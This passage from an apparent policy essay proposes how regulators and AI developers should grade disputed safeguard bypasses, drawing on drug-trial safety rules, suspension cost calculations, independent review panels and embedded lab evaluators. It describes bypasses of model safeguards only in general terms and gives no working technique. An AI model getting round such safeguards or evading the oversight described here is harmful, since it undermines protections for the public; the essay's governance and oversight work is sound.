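These studies suggest some rules for grading, though no regulator has adopted them for bypasses. Assessors should score each factor separately, as Aviv's participants did, before anyone works out a grade. They would record which task the output helps with, what skill the user would otherwise need, which baseline tools failed, how often the technique works and how hard it was to find. Someone else would then look up the grade, because an assessor who can see that one more point will turn "medium" into "high" may be tempted to adjust the score.

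Before grading the disputed case, each assessor should grade a few old reports and discuss any differences with the others. These reports should include a severe bypass and one close to the boundary between two grades. This calibration can expose misreadings, but making it longer does not reliably improve agreement. Aviv's participants had only two practice examples, while agreement remained low in Brazil after 12 hours of training.

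In the disputed case, all assessors should submit written scores and reasons before they discuss it. A senior expert's review of a junior assessor's answers, as in the October drug study, is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it cannot show whether two people working separately would have agreed. Assessors could change their scores after the discussion, as long as both versions stay on record.

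The published decision should give every assessor's grade as well as the final one. Grades of 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as grades of 0, 2 and 4, but a regulator should be much more hesitant to withdraw a model based on the second set. Kappa isn't meaningful for a single case, but once there are enough cases, the regulator should publish raw agreement, kappa or alpha with its 95% interval, and the number of cases in each grade.

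## What applies while developer and regulator disagree

Careful assessors can still grade a bypass differently, and a review panel needs time to rule. Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether people can keep using the model. In June 2026 the US government made that decision with an export-control order. Drug regulators in Europe and the United States have opposite standing rules for a similar disagreement, in which a doctor blames a drug for a patient's illness and the company doesn't.

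### Whose opinion counts in a drug trial

In a European trial, the investigator (the doctor responsible for the trial at a hospital) reports serious events to the sponsor, usually a drug company, and gives an opinion on whether the drug caused them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), the sponsor may not downgrade that opinion. A sponsor that disagrees must send the regulator both opinions. If the investigator hasn't given an opinion, the sponsor must ask for one. The British guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*, which covers rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, also bans sponsors from downgrading the investigator's opinion.

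The ban applies only to downgrades. A sponsor may upgrade an event from "unrelated" to "related", according to *(Serious) adverse events and SUSARs* from CCMO, the Dutch committee that oversees medical research. If nobody can judge the cause despite every effort, the event counts as related. Investigators can later change their assessment, which CCMO treats as relevant information, but the sponsor can't change it for them.

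In the United States, the sponsor of a drug trial decides whether to send an urgent report when it disagrees with the investigator. Under the FDA's 2021 draft guidance, the sponsor should not send one if the investigator blames the drug but the sponsor finds no evidence against it, and must send one if it finds evidence that the investigator missed. The research contractor Prometrika explains that the final guidance of December 2025 keeps this rule because the sponsor generally runs the global safety database and so has more information.

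Suppose a 75-year-old in a trial has a heart attack and the doctor suspects the drug. The sponsor compares results from every hospital and finds no more heart attacks among people taking the drug than among those taking a placebo. If the reaction was unexpected, a European regulator would still receive the case with both opinions attached, but the FDA would not receive it as an urgent report.

The European rule protects against a company dismissing a doctor's suspicion because it wants to sell the drug, but European regulators receive more false alarms as a result. The American rule protects against large numbers of suspicions from doctors who have each seen only a few patients, but it makes the FDA rely more on the company's honesty.

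Under FDA rules, however, the sponsor must treat an event as serious or life-threatening if either the sponsor or the investigator considers it so. The FDA wants both opinions to count because missing a serious event could hide a significant safety problem. So in both systems, the more severe assessment prevails on some questions.

The American argument has some force for AI, since the developer has the logs and the model. But a drug company knows more mainly because it can compare many patients, and no outsider can repeat what happened to one of them, whereas an outside tester can repeat a bypass. Disputes over severity should also be much rarer than adverse events in drug trials, so extra false alarms would be less of a burden. The European rule is therefore the better model, although it covers only opinions about causality and what goes into a report, and extending it to severity grades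 is a proposal.

### The provisional grade

The proposed rule has three parts:

1. The developer and the regulator each file a grade with written reasons.
2. The higher grade that the evidence supports becomes the provisional grade and applies until the review panel rules.
3. Either side may change its grade only if it files new evidence.

A grade counts as supported if it passes a minimum evidence test. The report must be valid, and either an independent tester must have reproduced the output or a complete log must match the developer's records. The side proposing the grade must also explain which anchor on the severity scale the output meets and which baseline tools failed to match that output.

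Suppose the regulator grades a bypass 4 because it fears the bypass could reveal unknown flaws in hospital software. The only output on file is an exploit for a known flaw, which a novice could not have written alone. That meets the anchor for grade 2. If the developer has filed a 1, the provisional grade is 2. The regulator's 4 stays on record as its opinion, and the regulator can argue for it again with better evidence.

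The rule applies to both severity grades proposed earlier, the one that guides emergency measures and the one that sets the urgency of a permanent repair.

Written reasons matter more in disputes over AI safeguard bypasses than in drug safety. The FDA once considered making sponsors explain any disagreement with an investigator over whether an event was life-threatening, but concluded that the reasons were not always important. In the Fable 5 dispute, a form showing only Anthropic's "1" and the government's "4" would have hidden that they were using different baselines.

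New evidence could be a test result, a recovered log or proof that someone has used the technique in an attack. A new argument about old evidence should go to the panel. Progress in negotiations should not count, because otherwise a regulator could offer a lower grade in return for an unrelated concession, or a developer could demand one. Under European drug law, significant new information is also a reason to reopen a case. The deadline restarts, and the sponsor has 15 days to send a follow-up report. Two days would be more sensible for a disputed bypass, since people may be losing access to the model.

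The Dutch practice of treating an unassessable event as related to the drug should apply to a bypass only when the developer is responsible for the missing evidence. Otherwise, anyone could obtain a high grade by making a claim that nobody could test. If the developer has deleted the old configuration or won't share its logs, the tester should assume that they would have supported the higher grade. A regulator that withholds its own evidence from everyone, including cleared staff and the tester, should not be able to rely on it.

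Anthropic's draft scale also sets a minimum grade, but this offers little protection if the developer does the calculation and chooses a generous baseline. Under the rule proposed here, the regulator can file its own grade before the minimum applies.

### When the reporter has a stake

The reporter has seen the bypass at first hand, as a trial investigator has seen the patient. But reporters often have a financial interest in the result, which is a reason not to give their opinions the same protection as an investigator's. Besides investing in Anthropic, Amazon distributed Fable 5 through its cloud service and developed its own AI models, so it could have gained customers if Fable 5 became unavailable. A reporter who is only a customer may want a discount or a less restrictive safeguard.

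The proposal here is to divide the investigator's role between the reporter and an independent tester. The reporter provides the original observation, which the developer must pass on unaltered. The tester then reproduces the bypass, records what it unlocked and decides whether the evidence supports each side's grade. The developer and regulator may dispute these findings in writing but may not replace them. The reporter may suggest a grade, but it goes on file only as an opinion. Reporters should also declare any shares, contracts or competing products.

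Once a tester has reproduced a bypass, the reporter's motives have little bearing on whether it works, but they may have affected which models the reporter chose to test. For example, a competitor could find a weakness common to the whole industry and report it only in a rival's product. The tester should therefore try the technique on other models, including the reporter's own.

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, run a standing process to reproduce each bypass and its variants and test them on models across the industry. Both agencies can handle classified evidence, which would help when a report depends on intelligence. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it could not credibly test independently in a dispute with Commerce. Britain's AISI or a private testing organisation would be a better choice if it had no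 financial ties to the developer or the reporter.

If no independent tester is available within two days, the regulator's technical staff could do the first test. They should give the developer a complete log, and an outside tester should repeat the test as soon as possible.

### Would the rule reward alarm?

A rule that favours the higher grade gives an advantage to whoever is more worried. A regulator that fears blame for missing a danger might file a 4 every time. A competitor could also gain from emphasising the most frightening interpretation of its finding.

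The evidence test removes part of this advantage, as the hospital example shows. Separating the grade from the response addresses the rest. Drug safety rules already make a similar separation. Under eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the US rule for trials of investigational drugs, a sponsor that submits a report does not thereby admit that the drug caused the event, and may deny that it did. The report also does not stop the trial by itself. Likewise, a provisional grade should determine which measures the regulator considers, but the regulator should have to justify its chosen measure separately.

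This separation would also make developers less defensive. In June, accepting that the bypass was severe came close to accepting that Fable 5 should go offline, so Anthropic had a strong reason to resist a high grade. It would have less reason to resist if a high grade might lead only to a patch and a week of closer monitoring.

A provisional 4 could still frighten customers and investors, even if the regulator took no action. The parties should therefore keep provisional grades confidential unless users need to know them to protect themselves. After each ruling, the regulator should publish its original grade next to the final one. If its 4s regularly became 1s, people would have good reason to doubt the next 4. An overcautious regulator could still impose needless burdens for a few weeks, but removing that risk would mean letting a developer overrule a well-founded warning.

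### A ladder of interim measures

The table below lists escalating measures, adding closer monitoring and limited access to the responses that CNAS proposes, and gives the main drawback of each. The last column gives the proposed grade at which the regulator should start to consider each measure.

| Measure | What it does | Main cost | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Staff search recent logs for the technique and suspend accounts that misuse it | Staff time and less privacy; some attackers succeed before anyone notices | 1 |
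| Targeted patch | A classifier blocks the reported technique | More false alarms; variants may still work | 2 |
| Wider safety margin | Safeguards block more borderline requests | Many legitimate users lose help with routine work | 3 |
| Identity checks | Only users who prove who they are can use the affected functions | Delay, less privacy and the loss of users who can't or won't comply | 3 |
| Limited access | Only vetted organisations can use the model | Most customers lose it, including small companies and independent researchers | 4 |
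| Suspension | Nobody outside the developer can use the model | Everyone loses it, including people who defend computer systems | 4 |

The regulator should normally choose the least burdensome measure, or combination of measures, that deals with the danger. If a bypass only helps people write exploits, for instance, identity checks for that function might be enough, and other programmers could continue as before.

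Some measures are possible only if the developer has prepared for them. In June, Anthropic had to suspend all users because it could not check their nationality. A developer of a model with dangerous capabilities should therefore build and test an identity check before release, even if it hopes never to use it. It should also keep an up-to-date list of vetted organisations. A list agreed in advance might have cut the wait for limited access to Mythos 5 from two weeks to a day or two.

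Anthropic has promised to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe bypasses, but only "upon confirmation of severity". In a dispute, the two sides have not confirmed severity. With a provisional grade, the developer would know when to start mitigating.

Governments can also protect the likely targets. If a bypass makes attacks on water companies easier, CNAS's approach would include helping those companies secure their systems. This is slower than a patch but works even if attackers switch to another model, so it is a particularly good choice when the developer and regulator disagree about the baseline.

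### When suspension is worth its cost

Suspension has a certain cost and an uncertain benefit. Let *p* be the probability that the higher grade is correct, *H* the harm that suspension would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of suspension. To keep the calculation simple, assume that suspension prevents no harm if the lower grade is correct. The expected benefit is then *p* × *H*, and suspension is worth considering if:

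*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

*H* leaves out damage an attacker could do just as well with another model. *C* includes the developer's lost income, the work its customers can't do, and attacks that succeed because defenders have lost a useful tool.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the higher grade is correct. If it is, attackers will cause $300 million of harm in the first week, and then a patch will stop them. Suspension costs $10 million a day.

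| Situation | Cost of suspension | Harm prevented if the higher grade is correct | Suspend if *p* is above | Worth it at 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review date; lasts 60 days | $600 million | $300 million | Never | No |
| Lasts 18 days, as long as the June dispute | $180 million | $300 million | 60% | No |
| Ends after 7 days | $70 million | $300 million | 23% | Yes |
| Ends after 7 days, but customers who never return cost another $50 million | $120 million | $300 million | 40% | No |
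| Ends after 7 days, but attackers can do two-thirds of the harm with other models | $70 million | $100 million | 70% | No |

The first three rows differ only in how long the suspension lasts. Nearly all the benefit comes in the first week, before the patch is ready, but the drawbacks continue every day. A suspension with a fixed end date can therefore be justified even when an open-ended one would be a mistake.

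A review during the week helps even more. Suppose a test on the third day will show which grade is correct, and the regulator will lift the suspension if it is the lower one. The cost is then $70 million if the higher grade is correct and $30 million if it isn't. Suspension is worthwhile if:

300*p* > 70*p* + 30(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* > 30/260, or about 12%, roughly half the threshold without the test. The regulator can act on weaker evidence because acting by mistake would do less harm.

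The calculation should account for how much of the loss on each side can be reversed. Users can resume most of their work when a model returns, but a company that has moved to a competitor may stay there, as in the fourth row. A company can restore files from backups after some attacks, but nobody can restore a life or make stolen medical records private again. *H* should therefore be the harm that remains after any recovery. The more of the harm that is permanent, the stronger the case for acting before all the evidence is available.

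Even when a suspension passes this test, a cheaper measure may be better. Suppose that limiting access to vetted organisations costs $4 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm. Over seven days it costs $28 million and would prevent $240 million of harm. At a 30% probability, its expected net benefit is $44 million (0.3 × 240 − 28), compared with $20 million for full suspension (0.3 × 300 − 70). Full suspension costs $42 million more and would prevent only another $60 million of harm, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 70%. The regulator should always compare suspension with the next less restrictive measure as well as with doing nothing.

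The probability *p* is usually the least reliable number. Each assessor should estimate it in writing before seeing the calculation, and the regulator should use the full range of estimates. If they run from 10% to 50%, a seven-day suspension passes at only one end of the range. It would then be sensible to limit access for a few days while a tester looks for the missing evidence.

The formula is weakest for catastrophic harm. If a biological bypass could lead to $100 billion of harm, a suspension costing $70 million would pass at any probability above 0.07%. Nobody can tell from a single report whether the true probability is 0.01% or 1%, so almost any frightening story would justify a shutdown under the formula alone. The minimum evidence test therefore has to come first. Once a report has passed it, a very large possible harm is a good reason to suspend a model briefly, even if the higher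 grade is probably wrong.

In the formula's terms, the disagreement over Fable 5 was mainly about *H*. If Anthropic was right that other models gave the same help, *H* was close to zero and no probability would have justified a suspension.

### Emergency powers over medicines

Drug regulators don't publish a formula like this, but the law gives them and the companies several emergency powers. These powers differ in who can use them, how much evidence they require and how soon someone has to justify using them.

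| Power | Who may use it | Grounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent safety measure in an EU trial | The sponsor and the investigator | An unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefits and risks | The sponsor notifies the countries concerned within seven days |
| Suspension of an EU trial | A country where the trial is running | Justified grounds for believing that the trial no longer meets the legal requirements | Unless it must act immediately, the country first asks the sponsor or investigator for an opinion, due within seven days |
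| Clinical hold on a US trial | The FDA | Several, including an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury | The FDA explains its reasons in writing within 30 days, and answers a complete response from the sponsor within another 30 |
| Emergency suspension of an approved US drug | The health secretary, who may not delegate the decision | An imminent hazard to public health | The company receives prompt notice and can have an expedited hearing |

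None of these powers requires proof that the drug caused the harm. In Europe, the people closest to the patients can act first and notify the authorities afterwards. Under British guidance, sponsors should consider an urgent safety measure whenever a suspected reaction requires urgent action. AI developers should likewise be free to take any measure on the ladder without waiting for a severity grade. A cloud company that distributes the model could also suspend it on its own service, although a distributor with competing models should have to give its reasons.

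The FDA may order a clinical hold by telephone, so the government's June 12 call to Anthropic was not unusual by drug-safety standards. But the FDA must briefly explain the basis for a hold when it orders one. It also tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. According to Anthropic, even the letter that followed the call gave no details.

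A clinical hold is an imperfect comparison, because a drug trial usually has far fewer participants than a popular AI model has users, and the drug may not work. Fable 5 was already on general release, so withdrawing it was more like suspending an approved drug. US law sets a stricter standard for such a suspension, probably because many patients depend on approved drugs. It also makes one senior official personally responsible for the decision. Suspending a widely used model should require a similar level of authority.

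When the FDA places a clinical hold on a trial, patients already in it normally come off the drug, but the FDA can let them continue if that is safer for them. A regulator that suspends a model could likewise let a hospital's security team keep using it, provided the bypass didn't make that access dangerous.

A 30-day wait for written reasons would be too long for a model with millions of users. Under the proposed procedure, a named senior official would sign the suspension order and give brief reasons the same day. The developer would see the evidence within two days, though only its cleared staff would see secret evidence. The order would expire after seven days unless the official renewed it with an updated calculation. Renewal would often be hard to justify, because by then the developer might have a working patch, in which case a longer suspension would prevent much less harm.

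## Setting up an independent review panel

Under the proposed procedure, a suspension lapses after seven days unless an official renews it, so someone has to settle the disputed grade quickly. Drug trials use outside experts for similar decisions. When a company tests a heart drug at hundreds of hospitals, each hospital's doctors decide whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack, and they don't all apply the same standard. Many trials therefore send such cases to a central adjudication committee, a small group of specialists who classify each event again under one set of definitions.

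### How adjudication committees work

A committee normally works from a charter written before its first case. The charter defines each kind of event, lists the documents a case file must contain and explains how members vote. Trial staff remove anything from the file that would reveal which treatment the patient received. Often, two members classify the event separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a third member or the full committee decides. A rule for settling disagreements is much easier to agree on before anyone knows whom it will favour.

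Many trials also have a data monitoring board, which reviews the accumulating results for whole groups of patients, often knowing which group received the drug. The board recommends whether the trial should continue, and the sponsor decides. An adjudication committee instead classifies one patient's event at a time, and its classification normally goes straight into the trial's results.

A panel for bypass disputes should work like an adjudication committee, grading the severity of each bypass and leaving the regulator to choose the response.

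### Two trials with opposite results

The ENOS trial tested whether a skin patch that lowers blood pressure helps people who have just had a stroke. It enrolled 4,011 patients in 23 countries. The local doctors knew which patients had a patch, so two outside experts who did not know reviewed every serious adverse event. Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results*, compared the two sets of judgements and found that the experts rejected only 29 of the 1,473 serious events the doctors had reported.

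The table shows how many patients had each kind of event. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the patch had no effect.

| Event | Doctors' count, patch / no patch | Adjudicators' count, patch / no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious event | 522 / 509 (p = 0.57) | 520 / 502 (p = 0.45) |
| Another stroke | 57 / 32 (p = 0.007) | 47 / 35 (p = 0.17) |
| Extension of the first stroke | 50 / 37 (p = 0.15) | 59 / 37 (p = 0.021) |

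Adjudication did not change the trial's main safety conclusion, though it did change which kind of stroke looked more common with the patch. Godolphin and colleagues advise caution about the stroke result because they made many comparisons and the numbers are small. The adjudicators also disagreed with the doctors about some of the most important cases. The doctors thought the treatment had probably or definitely caused 27 events, but the adjudicators agreed about only 12.

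The result of PLATO, a trial of 18,624 heart patients, may have depended on adjudication. The trial compared a new drug, ticagrelor, with an older one, clopidogrel, by counting vascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The published rate of these events was 16% lower with ticagrelor. For *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) obtained the adjudication records from the FDA after a lawsuit. They point out that, according to FDA reviews, the hospitals' own reports showed a difference of only 8%, which was not statistically significant.

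The committee could upgrade an event, for example from angina to a heart attack, or downgrade it. Ticagrelor looked better whenever the committee upgraded an event in the clopidogrel group or downgraded one in the ticagrelor group. The committee's decision differed from the hospital's for 211 of the 1,878 events in the main result. These changes favoured ticagrelor 139 times and clopidogrel 72 times, with an imbalance in vascular deaths (59 to 23), heart attacks (73 to 45) and strokes (7 to 4).

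Serebruany and colleagues calculate that such an uneven split would happen by chance once in 485 trillion trials. That figure is far too high. If each of the 211 changes were equally likely to favour either drug, the chance would be about 1 in 200,000. Some of their confidence intervals also exclude the corresponding estimates, so their counts are more reliable than their statistics. Chance is still a poor explanation for the split, but a real benefit from ticagrelor could account for part of it, because a committee looking for missed events would find more of them in the group that had more events.

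Serebruany has criticised the trial since at least 2012, and the reanalysis includes no reply from the trial's investigators. Some of the evidence in the reanalysis supports the investigators. Across all 10,704 adjudications, including bleeding and other events outside the main result, disagreements were almost balanced, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel. Fewer patients on ticagrelor died of any cause (4.5% against 5.9%), and reclassifying causes of death can't produce that difference. Serebruany and colleagues also accept they have no proof that the committee knew which drug each patient had taken.

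The sponsor approved the committee's membership. The charter did not explain how members were to be chosen, and an FDA inspector found no documents that did. This makes it hard to show now that the committee was fair, even if it was.

### When a panel is worth its cost

The two trials suggest that a panel is most useful when a small change in classification would change a decision. The safety conclusion in ENOS would have been the same without adjudicators, and Godolphin and colleagues recommend saving money by reviewing only major outcomes or events that are hard to diagnose. They also cite guidance from drug regulators that adjudication is especially useful when the original assessors know who received the treatment, or when the judgement is partly subjective. Both conditions apply to a bypass dispute, in which the developer and the regulator also have a stake in the classification.

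Sidhu and colleagues note that one public database of AI incidents uses several classification systems, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a model needs a single severity grade, so it can't simply record every classification as a database can.

The size of the proposed panel would depend on the dispute. If the two sides' grades are one apart and neither is a 4, a single panel member would rule from the written file, as a single adjudicator did for each event in ENOS. Five members would hear the case if the grades are further apart or if only one side has filed a 4, because the regulator starts to consider suspension at that grade.

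### A charter for bypass disputes

The regulator should consult developers and people who report bypasses, then publish the panel's charter before any dispute begins. The rules below are proposed terms for that charter.

The panel would keep a standing list of about 30 people and draw five by lot for each large case: two specialists in the relevant kind of attack, one person who defends the systems it threatens, one expert in testing language models, and one person with experience of adjudication or statistics. The developer and the regulator could each reject one name. The panel would publish the result of the draw so that, unlike with PLATO's committee, it would be clear how the members were chosen.

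**Conflicts of interest.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That is a sensible minimum, but members should also have done no paid work for the developer, the reporter or the regulator in the past two years, and have no close personal relationship with anyone involved. Barring everyone who has worked for a competing developer would probably exclude most qualified people, so members should declare those ties and let the parties decide whether to use their rejection.

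**Blinding.** A bypass file is harder to blind than a patient's record, but members can do without some information until they have submitted their scores:

| Information | Can the panel withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Each side's proposed grade | Yes |
| The reporter's identity | Usually |
| Names of the comparison models | Usually, by using code letters |
| The developer's identity | Sometimes, but news coverage or the model's style may reveal it |
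| The output and the date | No, because members need both to judge capability gain |

In June 2026, any expert would have recognised the Fable 5 case even with the developer's name removed. After grading each case, members should therefore write down which developer they think is involved. If members who guess correctly give consistently different grades from those who don't over many cases, knowing the developer's identity is probably affecting their judgement.

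Blinding the panel helps little if one side controls the evidence it sees. Serebruany and colleagues raise the possibility that PLATO's committee received fuller records for one drug than for the other. The independent tester who reproduced the bypass should assemble the case file, and both parties should be able to add documents but not remove any.

The tester would need the preserved model and safeguards, the logs and the comparison models. Panel members could ask for more tests but would rarely need to run the model themselves. They would also rarely need to see the prompts that make the technique work, because they are grading what it unlocks, how reliably it works and how hard it was to find. The tester should keep those prompts sealed. In a biology case, only the two specialists should see the full output, and they should read it on a secure computer that doesn't allow copying.

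**Deadlines.** The panel should rule within seven days if the regulator has suspended the model or limited access to it, and within 30 days otherwise. Experts can work quickly once they have the evidence. ENOS adjudicators finished 88% of cases within 24 hours of first looking at them, but 9% took at least 90 days because information was missing. The bypass panel should therefore rule on the evidence it has at the deadline and reopen the case if something important turns up later.

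Either the developer or the regulator could appeal to five other panel members within 14 days, but only on the grounds of new evidence or a clear error. The first ruling would apply in the meantime. The reporter should also be able to appeal if the developer and regulator have agreed on a low grade, since otherwise nobody would challenge it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar right for developers' own grading schemes. Under their proposal, an independent expert would check the grade, and a developer could override the expert only if its leadership signed off and the override appeared in published statistics.

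Once a fix is in place, the panel should publish its ruling, each member's grade and reasons, the baseline it used and any conflicts of interest. It should describe the bypass only in general terms and say what it has left out.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two developers have recently given outside evaluators much deeper access than a panel could expect to get by asking during a crisis. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, as the arrangements for METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI show:

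| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
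| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company kept the power to require redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

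A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. A bypass panel should also distinguish publication from confidential sharing, and its charter should name in advance who may read the unredacted ruling, including the regulator and any legislative committee that oversees it.

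An outsider can review redactions without revealing the redacted material. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. A panel could publish the same kind of assessment with each ruling.

OpenAI's terms have an extra restriction, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*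 (2026) describes it as "scoped", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers only six weeks of work on the company's internal alignment tests.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and observing cool-off periods. These rules matter because evaluators can become valuable to the companies they assess. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

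These assessments mostly concern how models behave during training and internal use, so much of this work would not cover a disputed bypass of a public model. But evaluators who already have security clearance, equipment and knowledge of the company's systems could check a preserved model within hours. Developers should add this task to their agreements.

### Choosing a host

A panel also needs an organisation to keep its list of members, protect its files and arrange tests. There are four obvious candidates:

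| Host | Independence | Access | Skill | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with the NSA | Weak if Commerce is a party to the dispute | Good, including classified evidence | High | Can advise agencies that have power to act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Good in a dispute between an American developer and regulator | Needs the developer's cooperation | High | Little or none over American companies |
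| Clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC | Good if developers don't control its funding | Receives reports from many sources but sees little inside companies | Experienced in coordinating fixes; would need AI specialists | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on their contracts | Best | High | None, and the developer can end the arrangement |

CNAS favours CAISI and the NSA. In its proposal, they would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, share findings across the government and authorise public disclosure. This would give officials much better information than they had in June, but a developer in a dispute with Commerce would not get an independent hearing.

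AISI is a credible tester, but it might be unable to access the model in an American dispute. Under the June order, AISI's British staff would have needed a licence to examine the models involved. A US agency may also be unwilling to share secret evidence with a foreign government's testers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them against a standard scale, coordinate fixes and disclosure, and reward the people who report bypasses. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. It would also publish how many bypasses each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Those figures would make it much harder for a developer to grade its own failures leniently without anyone noticing.

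The clearinghouse is the best of the four hosts, with some changes. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version, participating developers fund the bounties and help write the scale. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary payments, because no company could withdraw its money after an unfavourable ruling. The panel should be separate from the staff who grade incoming reports, or it would hear appeals against its own organisation. AISI or CAISI could do the testing, depending on which governments are involved, and embedded evaluators could supply evidence from inside the company.

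### The case against a panel

The most obvious objection to a panel is that a review takes days, while an attacker may need only hours. The provisional grade mostly solves this problem because it lets the regulator act before the panel meets. The panel would cause real delay only if officials thought they had to wait for its ruling before acting, so the charter should state that they don't.

Capture is harder to prevent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the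 people being audited would normally have to step aside.

The point about authority is the strongest, and it applies to every voluntary arrangement. The point about staff may be weakening, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Drawing members by lot from a wide list, including people from hospitals, banks and universities, would reduce the influence of any one social circle, but some would remain because the people who understand these models best tend to know each other. Personal ties could also favor the government, since a panel of former intelligence officials might be too ready to believe their old colleagues.

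Every additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and, in a separate incident, systematically probed its public systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. A panel holding working bypasses for several companies' models would be a much more attractive target. This is the main reason to leave the prompts with the tester and give panel members only what they need to choose a grade.

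Finally, a regulator has a legal duty to protect the public and cannot hand it to a panel of five outsiders. If officials suspended a model or left it online because a panel told them to, it would be unclear whom the public should hold responsible. This is a good argument against letting a panel decide whether a model stays online, but a weaker one against letting it decide a severity grade.

### Should the ruling bind?

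Drug trials already separate classifying an event from deciding what to do about it. In ENOS, every analysis used the adjudicators' classification, even when the local doctor disagreed. A data monitoring board recommends whether to stop a trial and leaves the decision to others. A bypass panel's ruling should likewise bind both sides on the grade but only inform the choice of measure. After a ruling of 2, neither the regulator nor the developer could describe the bypass as any other grade. The regulator could still impose a measure intended for a higher grade, but a senior official would have to explain why in writing.

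An advisory panel would be easier to create because it would need no new law. CNAS's standing process would work this way, informing the government's decisions without making them. But officials or developers might cite the panel only when it agreed with them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluators inside companies may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions. An advisory panel would be a reasonable start if the developer and regulator had to publish their reasons for rejecting a ruling.

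Even a binding low grade would not have overturned the June order, because the order's legal grounds did not depend on the severity of Amazon's bypass. However, officials would have had to defend the order on those grounds alone.

A ruling is also hard to apply when the government keeps its criteria secret. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for the voluntary pre-release testing that Executive Order 14409 created. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials described the framework to large AI companies at a closed meeting and did not plan to publish the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from smaller developers. A group of Democratic senators asked for public rules, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request.

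Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the framework covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term clearly. It also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that the government may have good reason to classify the benchmark it uses for testing but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. This distinction is right, because publishing the test questions could help developers train models to pass them and might help attackers, while publishing the grades, deadlines and names of the responsible officials would carry neither risk.

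If a government wants to rely on a secret test in a bypass dispute, it should show the test to panel members with security clearance. Those members could then say publicly whether the result supports the proposed grade. If the government refuses, the panel should apply its own published scale and disregard the secret result. The government could still act under its national security powers, but it could not claim that an independent panel had confirmed how dangerous the bypass was.

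## Three reports taken through the procedure

Nobody has yet used the proposed rules in a real dispute, so the best available test is to work through three cases: Amazon's finding about Fable 5, a US government test of four chatbots, and an invented bypass in biology. All the grades and causality levels are illustrative. Where a company or government never gave a number, the one in the tables is either translated from its public position or assumed.

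Each bypass gets the two severity grades proposed earlier, called here the emergency grade and the repair grade. The emergency grade is measured against everything an attacker can use today, and the repair grade leaves models whose own safeguards failed out of that comparison.

### Fable 5, assessed twice

| Step | With what was known on June 12 | With what was known on June 30 |
|---|---|---|
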